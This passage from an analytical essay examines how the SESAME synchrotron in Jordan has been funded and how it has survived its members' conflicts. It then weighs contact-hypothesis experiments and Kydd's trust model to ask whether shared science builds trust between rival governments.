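When Llewellyn Smith took over in 2008, SESAME had a design and a building but, he writes in The National, "no money to put anything in it". The members had joined without expecting to pay for construction. Staff morale was falling. Rabinovici asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million, and officials inspected the site and agreed, provided other members paid too. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million on top of their regular dues. Egypt would probably have joined them, according to Llewellyn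 Smith, but the responsible minister changed during the upheavals of 2011.

The members' pledges helped bring in European money, which was meant in turn to secure those pledges. Lausi and colleagues write that the members' commitment encouraged the EU to act in 2013, while EUbusiness described the EU's contribution as a political endorsement that would help assure payments from local partners. Israel had already made its money conditional on that of others. Each contributor needed some assurance that the project it was paying for would be completed.

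| Contributor | Contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, Jordan, Turkey | $5 million each, pledged in 2012 | Paid |
| Iran | $5 million, pledged in 2012 | Unpaid |
| European Union | €5 million through CERN, for the ring's magnets | Delivered |
| Italy | €1 million for the cavities that accelerate the electrons, and almost $2 million for a hostel | Delivered |
| Germany, Switzerland, Britain, Italy | Most of the components for the experimental stations, called beamlines | Delivered |
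| EU funds, through the Jordanian government | 5 million Jordanian dinars for a solar power plant | Running since February 2019 |

CERN's engineers designed and procured the magnet system with SESAME's staff. In December 2013 a snowstorm collapsed the building's roof, and in September 2014 the staff ran the injection system in the open air after removing its plastic sheeting. King Abdullah opened the laboratory on 16 May 2017.

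The three members who kept their promise supplied $15 million, about two-fifths of the $36 million that planners had thought necessary for the ring, its supporting infrastructure and four beamlines. This excludes Jordan's spending on the site. SESAME opened with two beamlines. The members therefore paid for part of the laboratory themselves, but could not have finished it alone.

Members also pay only part of the running costs, although the approved budget has grown by about a quarter since 2022. Without the solar plant, which saves roughly $3 million a year, SESAME would need a budget nearly 50% larger. The laboratory depends on a German component from the 1980s to produce its electrons, and Rabinovici worries that the component will break down and stop the machine.

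### The shocks of 2010

On 31 May 2010, while the Council was meeting in Cairo, Israeli commandos intercepted a Turkish ship taking aid to Gaza. Nine people died in the raid, and relations between Turkey and Israel broke down for years. Llewellyn Smith considers this the most serious political threat SESAME has faced. He says feelings ran high until "wise words from the Turkish delegate" eased the tension. Turkey and Israel nevertheless both made the 2012 pledge, less than two years later. Llewellyn Smith also lists Turkey and Cyprus among the members in conflict, but describes no quarrel between them on the Council.

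Two killings in Tehran in the same year affected the Iranian delegation more directly. In January a remote-controlled bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a theoretical physicist at Tehran University. On 29 November attackers on motorbikes fixed explosives to the cars of two nuclear researchers, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Fereydoon Abbasi. According to *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (Dacey, 2010), Alimohammadi had been on the SESAME Council, Shahriari had advised the project and Abbasi sat on its Iranian advisory committee. But their involvement was slight. Llewellyn Smith recalled that Alimohammadi had attended only one meeting. He did not remember Shahriari, who, according to the records, had also attended once.

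Iranian authorities blamed Israel and the United States for the first killing. Opposition members blamed the government, claiming that Alimohammadi was a reformist who had planned to seek asylum in Sweden. After the November attacks, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that "the hand of the Zionist regime and Western governments" was undoubtedly involved. Nobody had claimed responsibility, and some people speculated that other organisations in the region were responsible.

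SESAME is an unlikely motive for the attacks on the three Iranian scientists. The head of Iran's atomic energy agency confirmed that Shahriari had worked on one of the agency's major projects, and the UN Security Council had put Abbasi on a sanctions list in 2007 for nuclear or missile work. The motive for killing Alimohammadi is less clear. Physics World's *Fear grips Iranian academics* described him as a mathematical physicist who had recently been working on dark energy, but Physics Today's *Who killed an Iranian physicist?* (2010) cited an analyst who pointed to his ties with institutions at the centre of the nuclear programme. Ynet found no known connection between his death and SESAME.

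Iran's leaders believed that a fellow member of SESAME had murdered Iranian scientists, yet Iran did not leave. Sixteen months after the November attacks, it made the same funding pledge as Israel. The pledge probably required little sacrifice from Tehran, and Iran has never paid the money. But Iran chose to stay when leaving would have been easy to defend at home.

### Sanctions and the unpaid dues

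Iran's overdue contributions and unpaid pledge together exceed two years of SESAME's budget. Llewellyn Smith accepts that sanctions are the cause. Rabinovici is more cautious, writing that Iran "claims that it recognises its commitment" but that sanctions obstruct it. International sanctions eased under the nuclear agreement in January 2016, and the United States stayed in the agreement until May 2018. SESAME opened between those dates, but Iran's special contribution still did not arrive. Many banks still refused Iranian business, so this does not prove that Tehran was unwilling to pay, but it leaves some doubt about its willingness.

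SESAME has kept Iran as a member and let its debt stand. That was easier because the four-way pledge was for construction, and Europeans could fill much of the gap with equipment. Unpaid dues are harder to replace, since donors would rather give a beamline than pay salaries. SESAME is short of staff partly because it has kept a member that cannot pay.

### The Gaza war

In July 2023, three months before Hamas attacked Israel, the governments of all eight members approved Iraq as SESAME's first associate member, a status meant to lead to full membership. The decision, which CERN announced in *SESAME, a growing focal point for regional scientific collaboration*, needed both Iran and Israel to agree. The two are known to have approved the same thing on only a few occasions.

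The war affected travel immediately. An Israeli professor who had planned to visit on 8 October cancelled, according to Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024). On 2 November the European Physical Society's *Statement by the Executive Committee of the EPS* (2023) correctly cited SESAME as a facility where both Israel and Palestine were represented, but representation alone is weak evidence of cooperation.

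The laboratory kept operating. An EU-funded beamline for tomography, which builds three-dimensional images from X-rays, received its first users in February 2024. By 2025 scientists were submitting about 150 proposals every six months, and the number of publications rose from 133 in March 2025 to more than 170 by July 2026. These figures cover users from many countries, but do not show how many came from Israel, Iran or the Palestinian territories during the fighting.

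The war seems to have hurt SESAME's plans for expansion more than its existing membership. In November 2025 a German official announced that Germany would apply to become an associate member. Cogeril's *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME*, which reproduced SESAME's own announcement, described Germany as the first, so Iraq had apparently not finished joining two years after the members approved it. Germany is a wealthy European state that already supports SESAME, so its membership should help the budget but will not bring in another Middle Eastern rival.

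### The wars between Israel and Iran

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. One of the strikes killed Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bombing. An Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute near Tel Aviv, one of Israel's leading research centres. Etemaad Daily's *Iranian missile strikes Israel's crown jewel of science* quoted an Israeli specialist on Iran who believed the strike was deliberate but could not be certain. Like other Israeli universities, Weizmann has links to the defence industry.

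On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a longer war with Iran. By May, Iranian authorities said that more than 30 universities had been hit, according to SciDev.Net's *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). UNESCO, which keeps SESAME's statutes, condemned the attacks. An Iranian-born signatory of a scientists' letter told Physics World that colleagues in Iran had watched institutions they built over decades under sanctions turn to rubble. Israel and Iran, both members of SESAME, had damaged each other's research institutes within a year.

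The Council still held its 48th meeting on 19 and 20 May, at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, a month before Washington and Tehran signed a ceasefire. ESRF (2026) listed all eight members but did not report which of them sent delegates. The Council has met outside Jordan before, so the war may not have been the reason for choosing Grenoble. The meeting would be strong evidence for the contact claim if both Iranian and Israeli officials attended, but much weaker evidence if either group was absent.

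Intelligence Online's *In Amman, advanced scientific research backed by Iran and Israel continues despite war* reported that research in Jordan itself was continuing "despite the war, albeit with adjustments". But the war was undermining the reason for choosing Jordan. The ceasefire broke down in July, and on 17 July Jordan shot down three Iranian missiles over its territory. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had been firing at American aircraft stationed there. Jordan's foreign minister said the attacks had "no justification", but that Jordan was not a party to the conflict and had long wanted constructive relations with Tehran (Al-Jnaidi and Sio, 2026, *Jordan rejects Iranian attacks, denies hosting US military bases*). If Jordan broke off relations with Iran, Iranian scientists might no longer be able to reach the laboratory their government partly owns.

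That danger remained in the autumn, when regional leaders were warning of another round of fighting (Associated Press, *Mideast leaders call for calm as fears mount of a renewed war*, 2026).

### Has any member left?

None of the states at the centre of these wars has left SESAME, but Bahrain has. It was a founding member and still appeared on the Jerusalem Post's list of members from around 2017, but Rabinovici's account of January 2023 omits it. Neither he nor Lausi and colleagues explain why it left.

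Pakistan may follow. Lausi and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their September 2025 article that it "has indicated its inclination to leave the organization", but gave no reason. The wars are a possible motive, since Pakistan does not recognise Israel. Money is another, since members with small science budgets often struggle to pay their dues. ESRF still listed Pakistan as a member in May 2026, as did Llewellyn Smith in July.

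### Commitment, or nothing to gain by leaving?

SESAME's supporters usually explain its survival by the members' commitment to the project, and there is some hard evidence for this. Israel, Jordan and Turkey each provided $5 million beyond what their membership required. Turkey invested again in its own beamline, the first built by any member. Petra, Jordan's state news agency, reported the beamline's inauguration in December 2025, six months after the first war between Israel and Iran. Turkey would hardly have made this investment if it had expected the organisation to collapse.

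However, the members' commitment seems weaker when it comes to the yearly budget. Rabinovici, who has every reason to present them well, writes that he is "sad to sense indifference to the budget among many of the parties". When SESAME opened, Toukan told CBS News that the project had been at risk of collapse several times. *Against all odds, joint Mideast R&D effort arises*, the CBS report, suggested that the chronic shortage of funds had threatened the project even more than the political rows.

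The alternative explanation is that members stay because leaving would achieve nothing. A member that stops paying can apparently keep its seat for years, as Iran has. The laboratory does no secret work, so a government loses nothing by letting its enemy use it. If Iran withdrew in protest, Israel would keep its access to the machine and gain a propaganda victory, and Iran would benefit in the same way if Israel withdrew. Staying requires almost no action, whereas a minister who decided to leave would have to defend the decision to UNESCO and the European donors.

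Low stakes explain what happened between 2023 and 2026 better than commitment does. The wars gave Iran and Israel strong reasons to break off contact, but neither had anything to gain by doing so at SESAME. Low stakes also explain why countries remain members while paying only part of what they owe. They explain the period before 2017 less well, because countries with little at stake would not be expected to pay for the ring.

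The two explanations therefore apply to different stages. A few governments and a small group of determined physicists had to care a lot to get SESAME built. S4D4C's researchers similarly credited its existence to both the physicists and the money and diplomacy of UNESCO and the EU. Once the laboratory was running, it could survive on much less enthusiasm, as long as outsiders kept paying. Germany's president visited in 2026 and promised support for "years to come", according to *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026), so the members may not soon have to show how much they would pay to keep it.

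SESAME has also avoided the kind of alignment among members that ended CERN's cooperation with Russia, because no large group of its members shares an enemy it would want to expel. Several different quarrels divide the members, and Egypt, Jordan, Cyprus and Turkey all have relations with Israel, while Iran and Pakistan do not.

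## Who works at SESAME, and has it eased any conflict between its members?

Egyptian and Turkish scientists apply to use SESAME far more often than Israelis, who apply less often than scientists from any other member. The fullest published count is in Toukan (2024), *Herwig Schopper*, a talk at CERN by SESAME's director. It covers proposals from the first call, in 2016, to 30 September 2023, a week before Hamas attacked Israel and the Gaza war began.

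| Proposals from | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 156 | 21% |
| Turkey | 120 | 16% |
| Jordan | 92 | 13% |
| Iran | 90 | 12% |
| Pakistan | 74 | 10% |
| Cyprus | 30 | 4% |
| Palestine | 23 | 3% |
| Israel | 19 | 3% |
| Non-members | 125 | 17% |
| Total | 729 | |

Reviewers accepted 350 of these proposals. By late 2024 the total had reached 1,038, according to *The ICTP and SESAME* (Kamel, 2024), a talk by the Egyptian physicist who runs the infrared beamline. Her chart ranks Israel ninth, behind the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member.

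Demand has grown steadily. The first call drew 55 proposals, of which 19 received beamtime, and the last one before the Gaza war drew 157. SESAME has kept to two calls a year since then, through both wars between Israel and Iran. Its twelfth call, for beamtime in the first half of 2027, closed on 22 September 2026. SESAME had 1,538 registered users in 2023, according to its *The road ahead for the next five years*, and the number had grown by half by July 2026.

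### Who has come in person

SESAME does not appear to publish how many Israelis, Palestinians or Iranians have visited, or how many experiments mixed rival nationalities, but the number of visits can be roughly estimated from proposals. If Israeli proposals in all the calls before the Gaza war succeeded at the average rate, about nine went ahead. SESAME usually pays for two people per experiment, which makes about 18 Israeli visits. The same calculation gives about 86 Iranian visits and 22 Palestinian ones.

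The real figures for Iranians and Palestinians are probably lower, because success rates varied by country. According to slides from SESAME (2019), reviewers in an early call for the infrared beamline accepted both Cypriot proposals and one of three from Iran. They did not accept the only Palestinian proposal or any of the four from Pakistan, and no Israelis had applied.

Israeli and Iranian visitors must rarely have overlapped. SESAME had only two or three working beamlines for most of this period, so an Israeli team would have worked alongside one or two others, and about one team in eight was Iranian. On these assumptions, the two nationalities were on site together only a few times in more than five years.

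Some experiments at SESAME include scientists from hostile members. The clearest example is a study of ancient human remains, listed in Kamel's talk, that involves Cyprus and Turkey along with Egypt, the Netherlands and Japan. None of her examples pairs Israel with another member. Harvard Magazine's *A Ray of Light amid Middle East Devastation*, published during the Gaza war, claimed that Israelis and Palestinians were "together" at SESAME examining the fundamental nature of the universe. The article does not identify any such experiment, and SESAME is a light source, which is not used for that kind of physics.

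### How visits work

The way SESAME allocates beamtime does little to bring teams together. A team discusses its experiment with the scientists who run a beamline, who check that it is feasible before the international panel judges its merit. Successful teams then visit one after another. SESAME's *General Information*, a guide for users of one beamline, recommends two people per experiment because shifts run 24 hours a day. With only two people, one is often asleep while the other works, which leaves little time to meet other teams.

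Visits are also short. In an early presentation, SESAME expected scientists to come two or three times a year for a week or two. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist, told Horizons that he usually stays for a few days. Symmetry's *Shining with possibility*, written shortly before experiments began, follows the Israeli physicist Roy Beck-Barkai, who boards an early bus in Tel Aviv, reaches SESAME by 10:30 and is home by 7 p.m. Because the laboratory is so close, Israelis need not stay long enough to get to know anyone there.

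A light source also requires less cooperation than a particle detector. At CERN many institutes build one detector together and depend on each other's parts for years. At SESAME a team brings its own samples, uses a station that others built and takes its data home. Teams can include several nationalities, but the work doesn't require it.

The staff have the most regular contact with one another. When Laub visited for the Associated Press, an Iranian, an Egyptian and a Palestinian were among those working on the beamlines (*Despite conflicts, Mideast research center to launch in fall*, 2017). Maher Attal, a Palestinian accelerator physicist who had been with the project from the start, remembered colleagues "shouting and shaking hands with each other" when the electrons reached full speed in April 2017. People who spend years building a machine rely on one another, so the staff are better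 evidence than visiting users that shared science builds personal trust. But there are only 69 of them, and none of the journalists who described the staff mentioned an Israeli.

Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, told Horizons that visitors interact less with the staff than with each other, as most staff take a bus back to Amman at four o'clock. The laboratory opened without a cafeteria or dormitory, but it now has a 48-room guest house. Chris Llewellyn Smith, the former Council president, writes in *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (The National, 2026) that users talk over meals and while working on neighbouring stations.

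Committees and training projects probably produce more lasting contact. Beck-Barkai has represented Israel on the Council and served as vice-chair of the Users' Committee, so at least one Israeli has dealt regularly with colleagues from the other members. The EU has paid for several training projects, and the current one, SUNSTONE, runs until the end of 2027 and also brings in researchers from Africa.

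### Who cannot come, and who will not

Scientists in the West Bank live closer to SESAME than anyone except Jordanians, but they are among those who have found it hardest to use. By September 2019 no Palestinian proposal had won beamtime, according to Abbany (2019) in *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East*, part of a travel diary for the German broadcaster DW. But the Christian Science Monitor had reported in 2018 that a Palestinian team was already examining soil samples for pollution. Alan Boyle (2019), an American journalist on the same trip as Abbany, seems to support her account, since he listed the soil study alongside projects that were still pending.

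Travel is one reason. Road closures and military checkpoints can make a journey within the West Bank take far longer than planned, and Jordanian customs adds to the delay. Ahmed Bassalat, a physicist at An-Najah National University in Nablus, said that with beamtime he could leave in the morning and be home by night.

But Palestinians first had to win beamtime, and some of their universities relied on equipment from the 1950s. Abbany reported in a later instalment that about 75 per cent of SESAME's operating time went to proposals that reviewers had chosen on merit. The rest went to maintenance, upgrades, staff research and a little teaching. Giorgio Paolucci, then the scientific director, said the laboratory knew that some members had "an educational problem" and trained Palestinian students on site. Merit review favours countries with well-equipped universities. Competition may have become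 tougher since then. By mid-2023 reviewers had approved 294 of 572 proposals. If the later total of 350 counts approvals in the same way, they accepted 56 of the 157 proposals in the next call.

Some Palestinians who could have applied objected to the project. Maher Natsheh, then acting president of An-Najah, told Boyle that education officials had ruled out publishing papers with Israeli co-authors because "they call it normalization", meaning it would treat the occupation as normal. His colleague Sameer Shadeed accepted cooperation on daily matters such as crossing checkpoints, but said in *SESAME Field Trip* (Abbany, 2019) that he would not research a water shortage with "the occupier", whom he held responsible for it. Both objected to doing research with Israelis, and a neutral site could not remove that objection.

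Iranians take a different risk when they work with Israelis. Brian Rosen of Tel Aviv University, the first Israeli to lead an experiment at SESAME, had worked with several Iranians for three or four years at the University of Illinois. After he moved to Israel, he asked whether they would collaborate with him. They still had families in Iran and worried about what a joint paper with an Israeli could mean for them. Rosen hoped SESAME would remove this barrier, but his story suggests that it could not. He and the Iranians already got on well, but they were afraid of the Iranian government, and a shared laboratory does nothing to reduce that fear.

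Palestinian scientists have taken a slightly larger part in SESAME since 2019. By 2023 Palestine had submitted more proposals than Israel, and Bassalat helped to organise a symposium that SESAME hosted in October 2026 with the European Commission and UNESCO. According to the Palestinian news agency Wattan (2026), Kherieh Rassas, a vice-president of An-Najah, told the meeting that researchers in conflict zones have ability and ambition but lack the conditions and resources they need before they can use an international facility. She asked for a flexible scheme in which SESAME, university networks and donors would pay for research, open up facilities and data, supervise students jointly and make travel arrangements suited to a crisis. She also wanted the affected universities to help set research priorities instead of just receiving aid. Wattan's report mentions no Israeli participant and no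 cooperation with Israeli universities.

### What participants say

Hossein Khosroabadi, an Iranian physicist on one of the beamlines, told Laub in 2017 that the secret of getting along was to concentrate on science: "If you start talking politics, it makes a problem for us." Avoiding politics probably helps the staff work together without trouble. But their cooperation is evidence of contact and only weak evidence of trust, because colleagues who avoid the subject they disagree on have little chance to change each other's minds about it.

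Visitors give a similar impression. Gorfman has come three times, enjoyed working with an Egyptian beamline scientist and once shared a guest house with an Iranian. But he calls SESAME "just a drop in the ocean" for peacebuilding and says such encounters are "not at all unique" to it. He meets people from everywhere at light sources in France, Germany and Italy, and has worked with Iranians for years, so any effect SESAME has on him adds to contacts he would have had anyway. In late 2024 he doubted that he could persuade his students to go.

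Altın says that tension over Cyprus does not prevent Turks from working in Greece, and that the main problem for science in the region is money. He says he never thinks about a colleague's nationality, and Gorfman says much the same, but neither man says he learned this attitude at SESAME. Beck-Barkai told Abbany that people who use such machines are "by nature open-minded". If he is right, SESAME attracts people who need little persuading to work with rivals.

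Scientists' refusals to speak may be more informative than the published testimony. Horizons approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt, and none would share their views publicly. Some felt uncomfortable "talking about peace when bombs are falling", and others said politicians in the region do not listen to scientists. Published testimony therefore comes disproportionately from people who can praise cooperation without risk, such as Israelis, Turks and the laboratory's own staff.

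Charlotte Rungius's case study for S4D4C is still the main assessment by an outside scholar. She credits SESAME with strengthening research in the region and sees the first signs of "brain circulation", in which scientists who left come back or stay in touch. She advises putting the science first, arguing that SESAME will be most effective as science diplomacy if it does not try to be science diplomacy. The An-Najah academics give her argument some support, because a Palestinian accused of normalization can defend using an X-ray machine more easily than joining a peace project. But she studied the laboratory before the wars of 2023 to 2026, and her advice is hard to test because SESAME has always had both scientific and diplomatic purposes.

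### The conflicts, pair by pair

**Israel and Iran.** Officials from both countries have sat on the SESAME Council for years and have backed the same decisions, all of them about the laboratory, such as the 2012 funding pledge and the admission of Iraq. No message, agreement or change of policy between the two governments is known to have come from SESAME, and they have since fought two wars. The Council met six months after one of its Iranian members was killed in 2010, which suggests that it is resilient but is not evidence of better relations between the two governments. Iran has also been building its own synchrotron with help from European experts, so its scientists may come to need SESAME less.

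**Israel and the Palestinians.** Toukan told Laub that, after the UN General Assembly upgraded their status in 2012, the Palestinians asked the Council to list them in SESAME's charter as the "state of Palestine". Israel threatened to walk out, and Arab members persuaded the Palestinians to hold off to avoid endangering the project. This is the most substantial diplomacy known to have taken place at SESAME, although the story rests on Toukan's account and Israel's science ministry would not comment. Postponing the question protected the laboratory but did not bring Israel closer to recognising a Palestinian state. The two sides also did not need SESAME as a channel, since they already dealt with each other over permits and checkpoints.

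**Turkey and Cyprus.** Scientists from these two members appear to have made more progress than those from any other pair, as the study of ancient remains shows. But Turkey still does not recognise Cyprus, and neither government has attributed any step in their dispute to SESAME. Altın's remarks also suggest that Turkish scientists were already willing to work with Greeks, so the experiment may reflect a tolerance that existed before the laboratory did.

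**Israel and Pakistan.** There is even less to report. Pakistan has no relations with Israel and may leave SESAME. Rosen looked forward to meeting Pakistanis in the cafeteria, but the best-known story of Pakistanis warming to Israelis, about the technicians, took place at CERN.

On the evidence so far, the relations claim therefore fails for all four pairs. The founding member that left, Bahrain, had done so by September 2019, as Boyle's article shows. In September 2020, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which was only an observer at SESAME, established diplomatic relations with Israel through an agreement that the United States brokered. No current member of SESAME that lacked relations with Israel when the laboratory opened has established them since. Both Gulf states had reasons of their own, including fear of Iran, so their agreements do not show that shared science is useless, but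 they do show that governments in the region can change their policy towards Israel without it.

### Did SESAME ever promise peace?

SESAME's defenders can reply that this is the wrong test. Its statutes, as quoted in Harvard Magazine, provide for collaboration in research and free access for scientists from the member states, but do not require members to settle border disputes. Llewellyn Smith claims only that working together builds professional respect, which leads to tolerance. In a talk, Kamel quotes him as saying that "diplomatic science does not work" and that good science has to come first.

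By this standard SESAME has done well, especially for scientists with few alternatives. Altın finds that the extra experiments make his results more solid and easier to publish in better journals. He has also used Soleil, a French light source, but competition for time there is strong. Iranians who cannot easily get European visas can use SESAME instead. Kamel told Laub that she hoped SESAME would help women whose families or customs discourage them from travelling to the West alone.

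The reply fits less well with how supporters have presented the laboratory. Paolucci told The Christian Science Monitor that SESAME was "built on the philosophy of science diplomacy", and Rabinovici told Laub that after Oslo the founders had hoped to build "a bridge of understanding between Israelis and our neighbors". The political promise also helps raise money. In 2019 Bill Foster, a physicist in the US Congress, sought $10 million for SESAME's equipment by telling colleagues that scientists often get along when politicians cannot. Donors who gave for that reason are entitled to ask about the political results.

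In their 2025 portrait of the laboratory, Lausi and two other SESAME leaders judged that it had achieved its first original aim, excellent science, but that its second, giving hostile countries a place to work together for peaceful ends, "remains elusive". One of the three, Rolf Heuer, is president of the Council, so the admission goes against his interest.

Even professional respect depends on people meeting, and SESAME could report how often they do. Its users register and apply online, so the laboratory should be able to work out how many visitors came from each member, which teams mixed nationalities and which rivals were on site in the same week. It could publish the totals without naming anyone, which would protect the Iranians and Palestinians who have most to fear from being seen with an Israeli colleague.

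## Does trust between colleagues reach their governments?

For a laboratory to ease a conflict, its scientists would have to come to trust colleagues from the other side, and that trust would have to change how their governments act. Testimony from SESAME and the Cold War exchanges is weak evidence even for the first step, because most of the witnesses had chosen to work with foreigners. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested that step more carefully in football teams, cricket leagues and computer classes.

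Most arguments that shared science builds trust start from the contact hypothesis, which the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. He argued that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice if they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the support of the authorities. An international physics experiment comes close to meeting all four conditions.

For decades researchers tested the idea that contact reduces prejudice mainly by asking people how often they met members of another group and what they thought of that group. People with more contact were less prejudiced, but less prejudiced people also seek more contact. Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who meets whom.

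### Football in Iraq and cricket in India

Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians out of the Mosul area in 2014, and many of them believed that Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams in two cities for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either Muslims or fellow Christians.

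The mixed teams changed how Christians treated the Muslims they played with and against. Christians on mixed teams were 13 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

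Mousa also measured behaviour towards Muslims outside the league. Each player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a mixed dinner. Players could also choose whether to give a dollar to a Christian organisation or a neutral charity. On all three measures, Christians on mixed teams behaved much like those on all-Christian teams. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians just as much for Christian suffering, but they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups was arbitrary. The setting was favourable to building trust, because Islamic State had displaced the Muslim players too.

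Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams, and the teams to opponents. Men who had teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded more efficiently with other castes and favoured their own caste less. Playing against other castes generally had the opposite effect, so the benefit of contact depended on whether the men shared a goal.

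The Indian gains spread further than the Iraqi ones. According to Lowe's later review, *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), players also traded with and befriended men of other castes who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network.

### Computer classes in Nigeria

Riots between Christians and Muslims killed well over a thousand people in Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, in 2000, and since then the two groups have lived mostly on opposite sides of the river. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, drew a random sample of 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods that had seen violence. They offered 549 a free computer course and kept the other 300 for comparison. Twenty classes were mixed and ten had students of only one religion. For 16 weeks each student shared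 a laptop with the same partner, and nobody told the students that the researchers were interested in religion.

The partners got on well. Of the students, 69 per cent said they knew their partner "very well", and 92 per cent had been in touch with him since the course ended. The answers were nearly identical in mixed and single-religion classes. Yet four to six weeks after the course, students from mixed classes held the same stereotypes about the other religion as everyone else.

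Men from mixed classes did behave differently. In games where players could give real money to strangers or destroy strangers' money, they discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes did. But Scacco and Warren traced most of this gap to the single-religion classes, whose members discriminated more than men who had taken no course. Mixing seems to have prevented the harm of spending four months among one's own group, but to have done little to reduce discrimination otherwise. If so, a shared laboratory might be useful even if nobody changes their mind there, because the alternative is often a national laboratory where scientists meet only their own side.

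### How large the gains are

Reviews of research on contact between groups have become less optimistic as the methods improved. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's 2006 review covered 515 studies and concluded that contact clearly reduces prejudice. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) kept only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Of the hundreds of studies they looked at, 27 qualified.

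Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 experiments. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, or about two-fifths of the typical spread in people's answers. But larger experiments found smaller effects, as one would expect if researchers had left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. None of the experiments tested contact between races among people over 25, the age group of most senior scientists and ministers.

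To avoid the publication problem, Lowe's review includes only experiments that researchers had registered publicly in advance, along with the outcomes they intended to measure. It covers 41 experiments with 39,623 participants. The average effect is 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people answering yes to a question from 50 per cent to about 54. Where researchers measured both, effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than effects involving the people participants had met.

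Longer contact does not seem to solve this. Two Norwegian experiments randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, more than a thousand hours together. Soldiers who lived with members of ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

The kind of work colleagues do together may matter more than how long they spend together. Lowe describes an experiment by Arkadev Ghosh in a factory in West Bengal, where some production lines required constant coordination and others very little. Mixing Hindus and Muslims improved the Hindus' attitudes only on the lines that required coordination, although output on those lines fell. If the same holds for scientists, building a detector together at CERN should create more trust than visiting SESAME separately.

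Scientists' attitudes may change differently from those of young footballers, for example because scientists may cooperate for decades, longer than any experiment has lasted. The evidence still makes a limited form of the personal trust claim credible, namely that people often come to like and rely on the rivals they work with, while their opinion of other rivals changes little.

*How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) points out that most contact studies follow only the people who take part. To build trust between governments, a shared laboratory would have to influence officials who never visit it, and those officials answer to other people who never visit it either.

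### What joining tells a rival

By joining a shared laboratory, a state might also show its rival that it can be trusted, even if the scientists there form no friendships. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains when such a gesture works.

Kydd treats trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, but untrustworthy states also claim to be trustworthy. A state should cooperate only if it is confident enough that its rival is trustworthy, and how confident it needs to be depends on what it stands to lose.

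Suppose a trustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 4, exploiting a cooperative rival at 3, mutual hostility at 2 and being exploited at 0. Suppose also that its rival will cooperate if trustworthy and refuse if not. If *p* is the probability that the rival is trustworthy, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, and refusing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. The threshold would be higher if the state had more to lose from being exploited.

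Now suppose the state thinks its rival is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and the rival joins a shared laboratory. What this reveals depends on how many untrustworthy states would have done the same. If 90 per cent of trustworthy states would join and so would 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones, Bayes' rule for updating a probability gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 per cent.

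The state's confidence has risen by three points but is still well short of the two-thirds that would make cooperation worthwhile. If only 30 per cent of untrustworthy states would join, its confidence rises to 0.45 / 0.60, or 75 per cent, which is enough. The laboratory and the friendships in it could be the same in both cases.

| Untrustworthy states that would join | Confidence if the rival joins | Confidence if the rival refuses |
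|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 67% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |

*All rows assume that 90 per cent of trustworthy states would join and that confidence starts at 50 per cent.*

In the first row, joining slightly lowers confidence, which could happen if a laboratory offered technology that an aggressive state wanted more than a peaceful one did. In the second row, refusing reveals far more than joining, because nearly everyone joins. A government may therefore join mainly to avoid looking hostile, and its rival will know that.

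A more suspicious state is harder to reassure. If the state begins only 20 per cent confident that its rival is trustworthy, the rival's joining raises that figure to 22 per cent when 80 per cent of untrustworthy states would also join, and to 43 per cent when 30 per cent would. Neither is enough for cooperation in this example. Ten gestures as weak as the one in the second row would raise confidence from 50 to about 76 per cent, but only if each were independent evidence. Joining ten harmless scientific projects for the same reason shows little more than joining one.

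A gesture is convincing only if an untrustworthy state would find it harder to make than a trustworthy one, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted a treaty in 1987 that eliminated more Soviet missiles than American ones and withdrew from Afghanistan. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000, and he then let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A Soviet leader who planned to dominate Europe would have been unlikely to do these things.

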